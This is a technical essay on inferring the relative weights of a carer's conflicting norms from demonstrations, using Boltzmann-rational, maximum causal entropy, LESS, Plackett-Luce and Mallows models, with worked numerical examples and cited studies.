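*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines the Boltzmann-rational policy this way, with rewards in place of costs. The carer may choose a suboptimal action at the present step, but he judges each action as if he would choose optimally at every later step.

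The two forms can give very different predictions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a dose falls due while the patient is sitting down and the medicine is in another room. If the carer waits until she is in bed, the dose is certainly late, which has a cost of 1. If he fetches it now, there is an even chance that she stands up alone, which has a cost of 3.2; otherwise he breaks no norm. Fetching therefore has an expected cost of 1.6. With β = 1, the action form predicts that he fetches the medicine 35 per cent of the time.

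The trajectory form involves three trajectories. Its usual version for random environments multiplies each exponential by the probability of the chance events along the way. That gives $e^{-1}=0.37$ for waiting, 0.50 for fetching while she stays seated, and $0.5\,e^{-3.2}=0.02$ for fetching while she stands. The predicted rate of fetching is 59 per cent, because the formula treats the lucky outcome as something the carer could choose. Raising the weight of S only shrinks the 0.02, so even an infinite weight on the patient's safety leaves the rate at 58 per cent.

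This would distort a learner's estimate of the carer's priorities. Suppose he fetches the medicine 35 per cent of the time. A learner that used the trajectory form and held S at 3.2 would have to cut the weight of T from 1 to 0.05 to match that rate. The lower weight would imply that he hardly cares about punctuality.

Gleave and Toyer locate the fault in the entropy. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's own randomness. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes, some of which may be risky. *Maximum causal entropy*, a method due to the computer scientist Brian Ziebart and colleagues, keeps only the part that comes from the choices:

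$$H=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing the "bonus entropy" of a random environment. "Causal" means that each action depends only on the states up to that moment, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still states this condition in the same terms.

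The resulting policy has the same shape as the action form, but it uses a different cost. Leaving out discounting, and writing $c(s,a)$ for the weighted violations at the current step,

$$K_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a e^{-\beta K_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}.$$

The expectation averages over the possible random outcomes, so good luck no longer counts as a choice. In the action form, $V(s)$ would be the lowest cost available in $s$. When the carer has no further decisions to make, as in the medicine example, the action form and maximum causal entropy both predict 35 per cent. When nothing is random, maximum causal entropy gives the same probabilities as the trajectory form, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

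Adding an option to a state always lowers its soft cost, even if the option is bad. With β = 1, suppose a state's only continuation costs 1, and a second that costs 5 is then added. The soft cost of the state falls from 1 to 0.98, but the carer would take the bad continuation about 2 per cent of the time, which raises his expected violation cost from 1 to 1.07. The addition therefore makes the maximum causal entropy policy slightly more likely to enter the state, whereas a man who knew his own lapses would steer away from it.

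### From demonstrations to weights

Inferring a reward or cost from behaviour is known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Under a Boltzmann likelihood it goes as follows:

1. Propose a weight for each norm.
2. Compute the violation cost of each demonstrated trajectory and of the alternatives to it.
3. Normalise, by dividing the exponential for the demonstrated trajectory by the sum of the exponentials for everything the carer could have done.
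4. Score the proposal by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the demonstrations.
5. Change the weights in the direction that raises the score, and return to step 2.

For the trajectory form, the direction in step 5 is easy to compute. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives it as the difference between the feature counts in the demonstrations and those expected under the current weights. With violations as the features, and with costs instead of rewards, the sign flips:

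$$\frac{\partial \ln L}{\partial w_i}=\beta\,\big(\text{expected violations of norm } i-\text{observed violations of norm } i\big).$$

If the carer breaks a norm less often than the current weights predict, its weight goes up.

The carer broke S 3 times, P 11 times and T 16 times over his thirty occasions. The fit starts with β = 1 and a weight of 2 for every norm, and each round moves each weight by a tenth of the difference above.

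| Round | Weights (S, P, T) | Expected violations (S, P, T) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 | −20.79 |
| 1 | 2.70, 1.90, 1.40 | 5.2, 10.7, 14.1 | −15.26 |
| 2 | 2.92, 1.87, 1.21 | 4.1, 10.8, 15.1 | −14.61 |
| Limit | 3.20, 1.82, 0.98 | 3.0, 11.0, 16.0 | −14.36 |

The process stops when expected and observed violations match, which is the Bradley-Terry condition on wins restated in terms of losses. The process converges to the same log-likelihood as the Bradley-Terry fit.

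A learner can also keep a probability for each of several candidate sets of weights and update it after every demonstration. Suppose it considers only two candidates, one with S at 3.2 and P at 1.8 and the other with those weights swapped, and starts with even odds. Each time the carer goes into the bathroom, the learner multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by $e^{1.4}$, about 4. Each time he stays out, it divides them by the same number, so one refusal cancels one entry. After eight entries and two refusals, the odds are $e^{8.4}$, or more than 4,000 to 1. This confidence comes partly from considering only two candidates. They don't include a carer with only a slight preference between the two norms, whom ten occasions would not have ruled out.

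Step 3 is the hardest step when the behaviour is longer. A task with ten successive choices among five actions has nearly ten million action sequences. For maximum causal entropy, a computer can avoid listing them by working backwards from the last choice, computing one soft value per state. The possible movements of a robot arm through continuous space can't all be listed, and Bobu and colleagues note that practitioners usually sample a set of alternatives instead. The inferred weights can then depend on which alternatives are in the sample.

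### Inferring norm weights and norm formulas

Kasenberg and Scheutz use the action form in their method for recovering norm weights, but not as a theory of human inconsistency. They adopt the Boltzmann policy because it changes smoothly with the weights and never gives an action zero probability. They set β to 150, high enough that the policy closely approximates optimal behaviour.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on the three-by-three grid, with ten episodes of ten steps for each set of weights. They added two decoy norms that the demonstrator did not have, which were to avoid the good cell and to stay in the bad one. In three of the four tests, the decoys received weights close to zero, and the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy in every cell. In the fourth, the demonstrator gave a weight of 0.94 to avoiding the bad cell and 0.06 to staying in the good one. The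 algorithm gave 0.934 to avoiding the bad cell, zero to staying in the good one and 0.066 to avoiding the good one, and its policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused the error. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which they say makes the method impractical on real systems.

Their algorithm minimises the *relative entropy* between the observed policy and the Boltzmann policy. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another. The even spread over observed actions, which erased the carer's eight-to-two split, could easily be replaced with the actual share of each action. For the carer's thirty occasions, each with one decision, minimising relative entropy would then be the same as maximising the likelihood. With β still at 150 and weights that sum to one, the estimated weights would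 be 0.341 for S, 0.332 for P and 0.327 for T. Their order is right, but they look almost equal because, with β so high, even a tiny difference in weight implies near-perfect consistency.

Other methods infer the formula itself instead of assuming that the norms are known. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) used genetic programming, which breeds and mutates candidate formulas, to search for short formulas that the demonstrator violated less than random behaviour would. This gives each formula a score but no likelihood. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) supplied a likelihood based on maximum entropy over trajectories. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) replaced maximum entropy with maximum causal entropy so that the method would work in stochastic environments.

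In their method, a trajectory earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies the candidate formula and 0 if it does not. A *rationality coefficient* multiplies this reward and serves as β. For each candidate, the algorithm computes soft values backwards from the final step and adjusts the coefficient until the policy satisfies the formula as often as the demonstrator did. It then multiplies the probabilities of the actions and chance events in the demonstrations. A direct calculation would grow exponentially with episode length, so the algorithm merges equivalent branches of the decision tree into a compact diagram whose size grows at most linearly.

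The main test was a grid in which the agent slipped to the left with probability 1/32 at each move. The agent had to reach a recharging tile within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it stepped in water. The learner received six unlabelled demonstrations, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared eight candidate tasks, scoring each by its log-likelihood relative to having no task. The true task scored 27 and the runner-up, which left out the lava rule, scored 15, so the demonstrations were about 160,000 times more probable under the true task. "Avoid lava" alone scored −22, worse than random movement.

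A second test gave the learner a single failed demonstration. The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as the alternatives. Under the older non-causal model, the true task was the least likely of three candidates, though by only 0.01 in log-likelihood, and all three were less likely than having no task. Both tests are small, and the researchers chose the candidates by hand. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) addresses which candidates to try, and scores each by how improbable the demonstrations are under that candidate's maximum causal entropy policy, a measure it calls "surprise".

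A single formula cannot represent a norm conflict, however. If the learner proposes "S and P" as the carer's task, every option earns zero when the patient stands up in the bathroom, and the model predicts that the carer is equally likely to choose any of them, whatever the rationality coefficient. The formula includes both norms but does not rank them. To learn both the norms and their ranking, one would have to infer the formulas first, from occasions without conflict, and then their weights from the conflicts. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest combining the two kinds of inference but do not carry it out.

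*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a structured description of a task, using one Boltzmann distribution for the demonstrator's choice of plan and another for how well they execute it. Suppose the carer stays out one day to respect the patient's privacy, and on another day decides to go in but fumbles with the door until she has sat down again. The robot sees her standing alone both times. A model with a single β has to count the second occasion as evidence about his priorities, whereas a model with two could attribute it to his trouble with the door.

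### Five ways of staying out

Every form of the model divides by a sum over alternatives, so the predictions depend on how many alternatives there are. Suppose the gap between S and P is 1. If the carer can either go in or stay out, he goes in with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73 per cent. Now suppose the robot's software distinguishes five places in the corridor where he might stand while staying out. The five trajectories break the same norm by the same amount, but the sum counts each one separately, so the predicted probability of going in falls to $e/(e+5)$, or 35 per cent, even though nothing about the carer has changed.

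The opposite error is also possible. If the learner counts all five and the carer goes in 73 per cent of the time, the inferred gap $g$ satisfies $e^g/(e^g+5)=0.73$. This gives $g=1+\ln 5=2.6$, which greatly overestimates his devotion to safety. In general, counting $n$ equivalent ways of breaking a norm adds $\ln n$ to the inferred gap in its favour.

That addition can reverse the inferred priorities. Suppose the carer had gone in on only four of the ten occasions. His choices would then lean slightly towards privacy, with log odds of −0.41, but adding 1.61 gives an inferred gap of 1.20 in favour of safety. The learner would rank S above P even though the carer chose privacy more often, and more data would make it more confident in that ranking.

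Whether the action form makes this mistake depends on where the alternatives branch. If "stay out" is one action at the door and the five positions come later, the action form predicts 73 per cent, because it counts only the best continuation. The trajectory form and maximum causal entropy count all five continuations and predict 35 per cent. If the five positions are five separate actions at the door, all three models predict 35 per cent. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's calculation, every decision that makes no difference to the formula adds the logarithm of the number of actions to a state's value. These additions cancel when every branch has the same number of free decisions, but not when one way of resolving a conflict requires exact steps and the other leaves the carer free to wander.

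Counting every alternative can be right when the carer errs by accident. On a medicine dispenser, for instance, five wrong buttons may well produce more errors than one. But counting every alternative makes little sense when the carer first decides whether to respect the patient's privacy and then chooses where to stand.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 participants recruited online, three of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. Each participant chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. The first group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Using the preference measured in the first group, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, but 41 per cent did.

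Their remedy, called LESS, divides each trajectory's exponential by its total similarity to all the trajectories on offer:

$$P(\tau)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{-\beta C(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}s(\tau,\tau')}.$$

The similarity $s$ is greatest for two trajectories with identical features and falls as their features diverge. If we scale it so that identical trajectories have a similarity of 1, the five ways of staying out each have a total similarity of 5. Dividing each one's weight by 5 gives them the combined weight of a single option, and the prediction returns to 73 per cent. If the five are only half similar to one another, each has a total of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the prediction is 62 per cent. A *bandwidth* sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and Bobu and colleagues choose it automatically from the spread of the sampled trajectories.

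For the second group of participants, LESS predicted 47.5 per cent, the same as for the first, and the observed 41 per cent did not differ significantly from that. But the group had only 37 people, so a rough 95 per cent interval for the observed share runs from 25 to 56 per cent. That narrowly excludes the Boltzmann prediction, but it is too wide to show whether people ignore near-duplicates altogether or give them some weight. Each participant also chose only once, so the study measured variation between people, and one person's choices on different occasions might follow a different pattern.

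In simulations, LESS recovered the true reward better than the Boltzmann model when LESS had generated the demonstrations, and worse when the Boltzmann model had. The correction therefore helps only if people group similar options. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. They inferred each person's preferences ten times, with a different random sample of alternative trajectories each time. In the laptop task, the inferred preferences were more consistent under LESS than under the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but the difference vanished at 300 and 1,000. Consistent inferences can still be wrong, and the study could not measure accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

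The remedy requires choosing which features make two trajectories similar. For norm conflicts, violation counts are a natural choice. All the ways of staying out that leave the patient standing for one step then count as one option, wherever the carer stands. Bobu and colleagues justify this kind of grouping by arguing that the features contain everything relevant to the reward. Grouping by violation counts works only if the list of norms is complete. If the carer also cares about staying within earshot, standing by the door and standing in the kitchen are different choices, but a learner whose list omits that norm would merge them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work in which a wrong set of alternatives led to catastrophic errors in the inferred reward.

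LESS lost its advantage when Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of all 12 participants. With the smallest samples of alternatives, the Boltzmann model was the more consistent of the two. Their explanation is that a demonstration with few similar alternatives strongly influences the Boltzmann fit, and 12 demonstrations usually include at least one like that, which dominates whichever alternatives are sampled. The fit is stable, but it could be wrong because it rests on a few unusual demonstrations. Similarly, if a robot has watched one carer on thirty occasions, an odd route he took once could count for more than the many times he took his usual one.

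## Plackett-Luce and Mallows: a fresh ordering on each occasion

The Boltzmann models treat a reversal as noise in a choice made with fixed weights. In the Plackett-Luce and Mallows models, the carer instead draws a complete ordering of his norms on each occasion and follows it without error.

Three norms have six possible orderings, so five probabilities are enough to specify any distribution over those orderings. Ten norms have 3,628,800 orderings, which is far too many to estimate a separate probability for each. The Plackett-Luce model calculates each ordering's probability from one strength parameter per norm, and the Mallows model calculates it from a reference ordering and a single noise parameter.

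The Boltzmann models predict that the carer will go into the bathroom more often when the patient is likely to stand for longer. Neither Plackett-Luce nor Mallows could explain such a pattern, because an ordering contains no amounts.

### Filling the places one at a time

Plackett-Luce builds an ordering from the top by applying Luce's rule repeatedly. The carer picks the first norm from the whole list with probability proportional to its strength, then picks the second from those that remain, and so on. For an ordering σ of $m$ norms with strengths $v$,

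$$P(\sigma)=\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{v_{\sigma_k}}{v_{\sigma_k}+v_{\sigma_{k+1}}+\dots+v_{\sigma_m}}.$$

The carer's fitted strengths were 9.2 for S, 2.3 for P and 1 for T. S takes first place with probability 9.2/12.5 = 0.736, and P then beats T to second place with probability 2.3/3.3 = 0.697, so the ordering S-P-T has probability 0.513. The most probable ordering always lists the norms from strongest to weakest, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes, but here it accounts for only about half of all occasions. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces the Plackett-Luce model to Luce's axiom and to a 1975 derivation by Robin Plackett.

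To predict a conflict between S and P, we add up the orderings that place S above P. Either S comes first, or T comes first and S then beats P. Writing $V$ for the sum of the three strengths,

$$\frac{v_S}{V}+\frac{v_T}{V}\cdot\frac{v_S}{v_S+v_P}=\frac{v_S}{V}\cdot\frac{v_S+v_P+v_T}{v_S+v_P}=\frac{v_S}{v_S+v_P}.$$

The strength of T cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, go through the same sum for three computer programs when tests have established the order of only two of them. In longer lists too, the orderings of any subset of norms follow a Plackett-Luce model with the same strengths.

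For this reason, *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls the model context independent. A learner does not need to know whether the carer ranked only the two norms at stake or ranked all the norms and then ignored the rest. The same property makes the model indistinguishable from Bradley-Terry on the carer's record, because each conflict in that record is between only two norms.

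Plackett-Luce and the noisy-comparison reading of Bradley-Terry both explain a reversal by adding the double exponential disturbances behind Luce's rule to the norms' scores. They differ only in how long a disturbance lasts. In Bradley-Terry, the carer draws new disturbances for every comparison, whereas in Plackett-Luce he draws one per norm at the start of the occasion and sorts the disturbed scores once.

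### Norms to keep and norms to drop

The carer could also build his ordering from the bottom. He would first decide which norm he can most easily give up, then pick the next one to give up from those that remain. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, call this procedure repeated elimination and the top-down one repeated selection. *Learning Rank Functionals* (2014) describes the bottom-up version as a reverse Plackett-Luce model, which gives the probability of eliminating each item.

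Suppose he drops a norm with probability proportional to one divided by its strength. With only S and P on the list he drops P with probability (1/2.3)/(1/2.3 + 1/9.2) = 0.8, exactly as before. With all three norms on the list, the two procedures come apart:

| Ordering | Picks norms to keep | Picks norms to drop |
|---|---|---|
| S-P-T | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| S-T-P | 22.3% | 25.4% |
| P-S-T | 16.6% | 13.0% |
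| T-S-P | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| P-T-S | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| T-P-S | 1.6% | 2.1% |

T comes last 68 per cent of the time if he picks norms to keep and 65 per cent if he picks norms to drop. Safety (S) comes last 3.4 per cent of the time in the first case and 7.0 per cent in the second. Yet adding up the relevant orderings in either column gives the same rates for the three two-norm conflicts: 80 per cent for S over P, 70 for P over T and 90 for S over T.

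The difference arises because the double exponential distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail above than below. Picking norms to drop amounts to using its mirror image. The difference between two disturbances has the same distribution either way, so choices between pairs of norms cannot be used to tell which one the carer has. This is a case of Yellott's result that pairwise choices do not determine the distribution. Under the mirror image, Luce's axiom also fails for larger sets. If the carer can keep only one of the three norms, he keeps S 77 per cent of the time and P 18 per cent, which gives odds of 4.3 to 1, whereas the odds are 4 to 1 when only S and P conflict.

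A learner would need many complete orderings to detect this. If the carer picks norms to keep, each ordering adds 0.038 on average to the log-likelihood advantage of the right model, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 80. The choice of model doesn't matter for predicting which of two norms he keeps, but it matters more for estimating how often he puts the patient's safety last.

There is a little evidence about how people build rankings. In *Minimizing Time-to-Rank*, Li, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) watched people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk reorder lists by dragging items. Their strategies closely resembled selection sort, which repeatedly moves the best remaining item up to the next place, and insertion sort, which takes each item in turn and slots it into the sorted part. Selection sort works from the top, as Plackett-Luce does. But these people had a list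 on a screen and time to arrange it. A carer at a bathroom door may well start from the bottom instead, by asking what he can sacrifice.

### Counting pairs out of order

The Mallows model, which Colin Mallows published in 1957, starts from a *reference ordering* and makes other orderings less probable the further they are from it. The usual measure is the *Kendall distance*, the number of pairs of norms that two orderings place in opposite order. If $d(\sigma,\sigma_0)$ is the distance between an ordering σ and the reference $\sigma_0$, then

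$$P(\sigma)=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma_0)}}{Z(\varphi)},$$

where φ, the *dispersion*, lies between 0 and 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This φ is a number and has nothing to do with the formulas that the same letter stood for earlier.) At φ = 0 the carer always uses the reference ordering, and at φ = 1 all orderings are equally likely. Each further pair out of order multiplies the probability by φ.

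With S-P-T as the reference, the six orderings are:

| Ordering | Pairs out of order | Share before dividing by Z | Probability at φ = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-P-T | 0 | 1 | 54% |
| P-S-T | 1 | φ | 17% |
| S-T-P | 1 | φ | 17% |
| P-T-S | 2 | φ² | 5% |
| T-S-P | 2 | φ² | 5% |
| T-P-S | 3 | φ³ | 2% |

The shares add up to $Z=1+2\varphi+2\varphi^2+\varphi^3$, which factors into $(1+\varphi)(1+\varphi+\varphi^2)$. S stands above P in S-P-T, S-T-P and T-S-P, whose shares are 1, φ and φ². Dividing their sum by $Z$ gives

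$$p_{SP}=\frac{1+\varphi+\varphi^2}{(1+\varphi)(1+\varphi+\varphi^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\varphi}.$$

The orderings with P above T are S-P-T, P-S-T and P-T-S, which have the same three shares, so $p_{PT}$ is also $1/(1+\varphi)$. For the outer pair, S stands above T in S-P-T, P-S-T and S-T-P:

$$p_{ST}=\frac{1+2\varphi}{(1+\varphi)(1+\varphi+\varphi^2)}.$$

Longer lists follow the same pattern. In the Mallows model, the probability that two norms keep their reference order depends only on φ and on how many places apart they are. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) gives this probability as $h(\Delta+1)-h(\Delta)$ for norms Δ places apart, where $h(k)=k/(1-\varphi^k)$. At φ = 0.31, it is 76 per cent for neighbours, 88 for norms two places apart, 95 for three and 98 for four. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) instead writes the dispersion as $e^{-\varphi}$,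 so putting 0.31 into its formulas would mean a dispersion of 0.73.

Ragain and Ugander describe how to build Mallows orderings from the top as well. At each step, the chance of picking a norm falls by a factor of φ for every remaining norm that the reference places above it. Building from the bottom gives the same distribution, because reversing two orderings doesn't change the number of pairs on which they disagree. The difference between keeping and dropping norms, which matters in Plackett-Luce, therefore doesn't arise in the Mallows model.

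Under Mallows, however, the probability of keeping a norm depends on which other norms the carer ranks. Suppose S and T conflict while privacy is not at stake. If the carer has ranked all three norms, he keeps S with probability 88 per cent at φ = 0.31. If he ranks only S and T, they become adjacent in the ranking and the probability falls to 76 per cent. Someone using Mallows has to decide which of these the carer does, whereas under Plackett-Luce both give the same probability.

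### Fitting φ to the carer's choices

Assume that the carer ranks all three norms on every occasion. With S-P-T as the reference, his thirty choices have the log-likelihood

$$15\ln p_{SP}+5\ln(1-p_{SP})+9\ln p_{ST}+\ln(1-p_{ST}).$$

The first two terms pool the conflicts between neighbouring norms, in which he followed the reference ordering 15 times (8 + 7) and departed from it 5 times (2 + 3). The maximum is at φ = 0.306.

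| Conflict | Observed | Plackett-Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S over P | 80% | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| P over T | 70% | 69.8% | 76.6% |
| S over T | 90% | 90.2% | 88.2% |

Mallows treats all neighbouring pairs as equally unstable, which implies that the carer wavers between safety and privacy exactly as often as between privacy and punctuality. Plackett-Luce lets the gap between neighbours vary from pair to pair. Mallows fits only slightly worse here, with a log-likelihood of −14.53 against −14.36 for Plackett-Luce, and it uses one adjustable number instead of two. If the observed shares stayed the same, the robot would need more than 180 occasions of each conflict before a standard test at the 5 per cent level rejected Mallows in favour of a model with three free probabilities.

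The restriction affects the learner's confidence in the ordering more. With S-T-P as the reference, the best log-likelihood is −18.68, so the record is about 63 times less probable than under S-P-T. A learner using Mallows would conclude that the carer ranks privacy above punctuality. Under Bradley-Terry, the best fit that does not place P above T puts them level, and that makes the record only 2.8 times less probable. Since the choices are the same in both cases, the extra confidence comes from the assumption that one φ governs every pair. That assumption rules out a carer who is firm about safety and nearly indifferent between the other two norms. A learner should therefore doubt the Mallows ranking of P and T unless it has separate grounds for the assumption.

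A generalised Mallows model, described in Tang (2019), *Mallows Ranking Models*, relaxes the restriction by using a separate noise parameter, or dispersion, for each place in the ordering. With a dispersion of 0.25 for filling first place and 0.49 for filling second, the predicted rates are 79, 70 and 89 per cent. This model has as many adjustable parameters as Plackett-Luce.

Fresh orderings can produce cyclical long-run rates, but neither Plackett-Luce nor Mallows can reproduce them. A carer who adopts S-P-T, P-T-S and T-S-P equally often has such rates. Plackett-Luce rules them out because it inherits strong stochastic transitivity from Bradley-Terry. Mallows has the same property because the probability of keeping two norms in their reference order rises with the distance between them in that order. Modelling this carer would require a mixture of several reference orderings.

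### When the robot sees complete orderings

The reference ordering is easier to find if each occasion reveals a complete ordering. Suppose all three pairwise conflicts arise on each of ten mornings, and the carer's choices reveal S-P-T five times, S-T-P twice, P-S-T twice and T-S-P once. The totals match his original record: S over P eight times, P over T seven times and S over T nine times.

For $N$ complete orderings whose distances from the reference add up to $D$, the log-likelihood is

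$$\ln L=D\ln\varphi-N\ln Z(\varphi).$$

$Z$ is the same for every reference ordering, and $\ln\varphi$ is negative for any φ below 1, so the best reference is always the one with the smallest total distance $D$. This is the *Kemeny ordering*, named after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959 for combining votes. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* that this voting rule gives the maximum likelihood estimate under the Mallows model.

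For the ten mornings, the total distance equals the number of choices that go against the reference:

| Reference | S-P-T | S-T-P | P-S-T | T-S-P | P-T-S | T-P-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 6 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 24 |

S-P-T is the best ordering whether φ is 0.1 or 0.9, and φ affects only how confident we can be in that choice. The runner-up has four more pairs out of order, so it is less probable by a factor of $1/\varphi^4$, which is 10,000 at φ = 0.1 but only 1.5 at φ = 0.9. With single conflicts, the likelihood no longer has this simple form, and presetting φ can change which ordering is best.

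The dispersion then follows from the mean distance. Maximum likelihood picks the φ at which the expected distance equals the observed one. For three norms the expected distance is the sum of the three chances of a pair being out of order,

$$\frac{2\varphi}{1+\varphi}+\frac{\varphi^2(2+\varphi)}{(1+\varphi)(1+\varphi+\varphi^2)}.$$

The observed mean is 6/10 = 0.6, which gives φ = 0.314. This differs slightly from the 0.306 above because the single conflicts are a different kind of data, even though the counts match.

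Finding the Kemeny ordering is NP-hard, so every known exact method can become very slow as the number of items grows. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, use majority rules to settle the order of many pairs in advance, and report exact solutions for cases with up to a thousand candidates. For a carer with ten norms, a computer can try all 3.6 million orderings. Le Caillec and colleagues note that when the pairwise probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the Kemeny ordering matches the one from Borda's method, which ranks items by their average position. For complete orderings, that is the same as ranking norms by total wins, here 17, 9 and 4.

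A learner can fit Plackett-Luce to whole orderings by using the formula for the complete ordering, or by splitting each morning's ordering into three pairwise choices and fitting Bradley-Terry. OpenAI split human rankings in this way to train its language model InstructGPT. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that both methods converge on the true parameters, but that the estimate from whole rankings has the smaller variance in large samples. For three norms of equal strength, splitting raises the variance by only about 4 per cent. The greater danger is that the learner also treats the three choices from one morning as independent evidence, which makes its intervals about 13 per cent too narrow.

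### Bias and convergence

Tang writes the Mallows model in terms of $\theta=-\ln\varphi$, so a larger θ means a more consistent carer. He proves that the expected maximum likelihood estimate of θ exceeds the true value for every sample size. This happens because the learner picks the reference closest to the observed orderings, and the true reference is at least as far from them. Given a single complete ordering, the best reference is that ordering itself, at distance zero, so the estimate of φ is zero and the carer looks perfectly consistent however erratic he is. The bias shrinks with more mornings but persists.

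Even if the learner knew the true reference, the estimate of θ would still be biased upward. θ is a curved function of the mean distance, so samples with small distances raise the estimate more than samples with large distances lower it. An estimate from a few mornings will therefore tend to overstate the carer's consistency.

The reference ordering converges much faster. Tang shows that the chance of getting it wrong falls exponentially with the number of orderings $N$. For three norms his upper bound works out at

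$$7\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\varphi}}{1+\varphi}\right)^{N}.$$

At φ = 0.31 the bound is 5 per cent for 30 mornings and 0.04 per cent for 60. For ten mornings it exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing, but a direct calculation gives each neighbouring pair about a 6 per cent chance of being tied or reversed in the counts. Tang expects the error in θ to shrink only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, though he does not prove this. A robot that watches the carer for a few months could therefore identify his usual ordering with near certainty and still have only a rough estimate of how often he departs from it.

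### The same φ for three norms and for ten

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, warn against keeping φ fixed when the number of items changes, and they name a series of published experiments that do so. An estimate of φ from a short list of norms should therefore not be reused for a longer one. For any fixed φ below 1, the expected distance from the reference grows at most in proportion to the number of items $m$, while the number of pairs, $m(m-1)/2$, grows with its square, so the share of pairs out of order falls towards zero as the list gets longer.

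For the carer's φ of 0.306, the expected distance with three norms is 0.59 out of 3 pairs, or 20 per cent. With ten norms it is 3.6 out of 45 pairs, or 8 per cent, and keeping it at 20 per cent would require a φ of about 0.56. Boehmer and colleagues recommend specifying the expected distance as a fraction of its value for completely random orderings, then converting that fraction into a φ for each length of list. This fraction, the *normalised dispersion*, is 0.39 for the carer.

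Which version is right depends on how adding a norm affects those already in the list. The standard model adds each new norm at the end of the reference ordering and leaves the relations among the others unchanged. Two norms adjacent in the reference ordering keep their order with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$, however many norms there are. In the normalised model, adding a norm moves all the existing ones closer together, as if the new norm could land anywhere in the ordering. Boehmer and colleagues found that the real rankings they examined behaved like the normalised version.

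A robot's list of norms depends partly on its programmer's choices. Suppose the programmer splits off a fourth norm, about calling the patient's family, and it belongs between S and P in the reference ordering. S and P are now two places apart, so with the same φ the predicted rate for S over P rises from 77 to 88 per cent, even though nothing about the carer has changed. The learner would have to fit φ again, and the new value would change its predictions for every other pair.

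### Learning the distance from the data

Kendall distance counts every pair equally. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, object that in a list of search results, swapping the first two matters far more than swapping the 91st and 92nd. They replace the count of pairs with

$$d_\alpha(\sigma,\sigma_0)=\sum_i\left|\sigma(i)-\sigma_0(i)\right|^{\alpha},$$

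where $\sigma(i)$ is the position of item $i$, and estimate α along with the reference and the dispersion. A high α makes long moves up or down the list especially costly.

Their method first finds the reference using α = 1, which is quick to compute, and then fits α and the dispersion. They prove that minimising the total distance leads to the true reference in the long run even if the assumed α is wrong, so the shortcut is safe. The estimates of α and the dispersion converge at the square-root rate. However, their bound on the error in the reference at a given sample size is loose, which is a limitation of the proof more than of the method. For three norms, it would take more than 1,100 orderings to bring the bound below 5 per cent.

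Estimates of α from rankings of American college teams were about 1.09 for basketball and 0.44 for football. Low-ranked teams change places with high-ranked ones more often in football than in basketball. The model predicted better than Plackett-Luce, which needs a separate number for every team.

For the carer, α determines how a complete exchange of safety and punctuality compares with smaller changes. Moving from S-P-T to T-P-S shifts two norms by two places each, a distance of $2\cdot2^{\alpha}$. Moving to T-S-P shifts one norm by two places and two norms by one, a distance of $2^{\alpha}+2$. If α is below 1, the full reversal is nearer than T-S-P, whereas under Kendall distance it is further away. An α below 1 might suit a carer who on some days treats the medicine as the emergency and ranks safety last.

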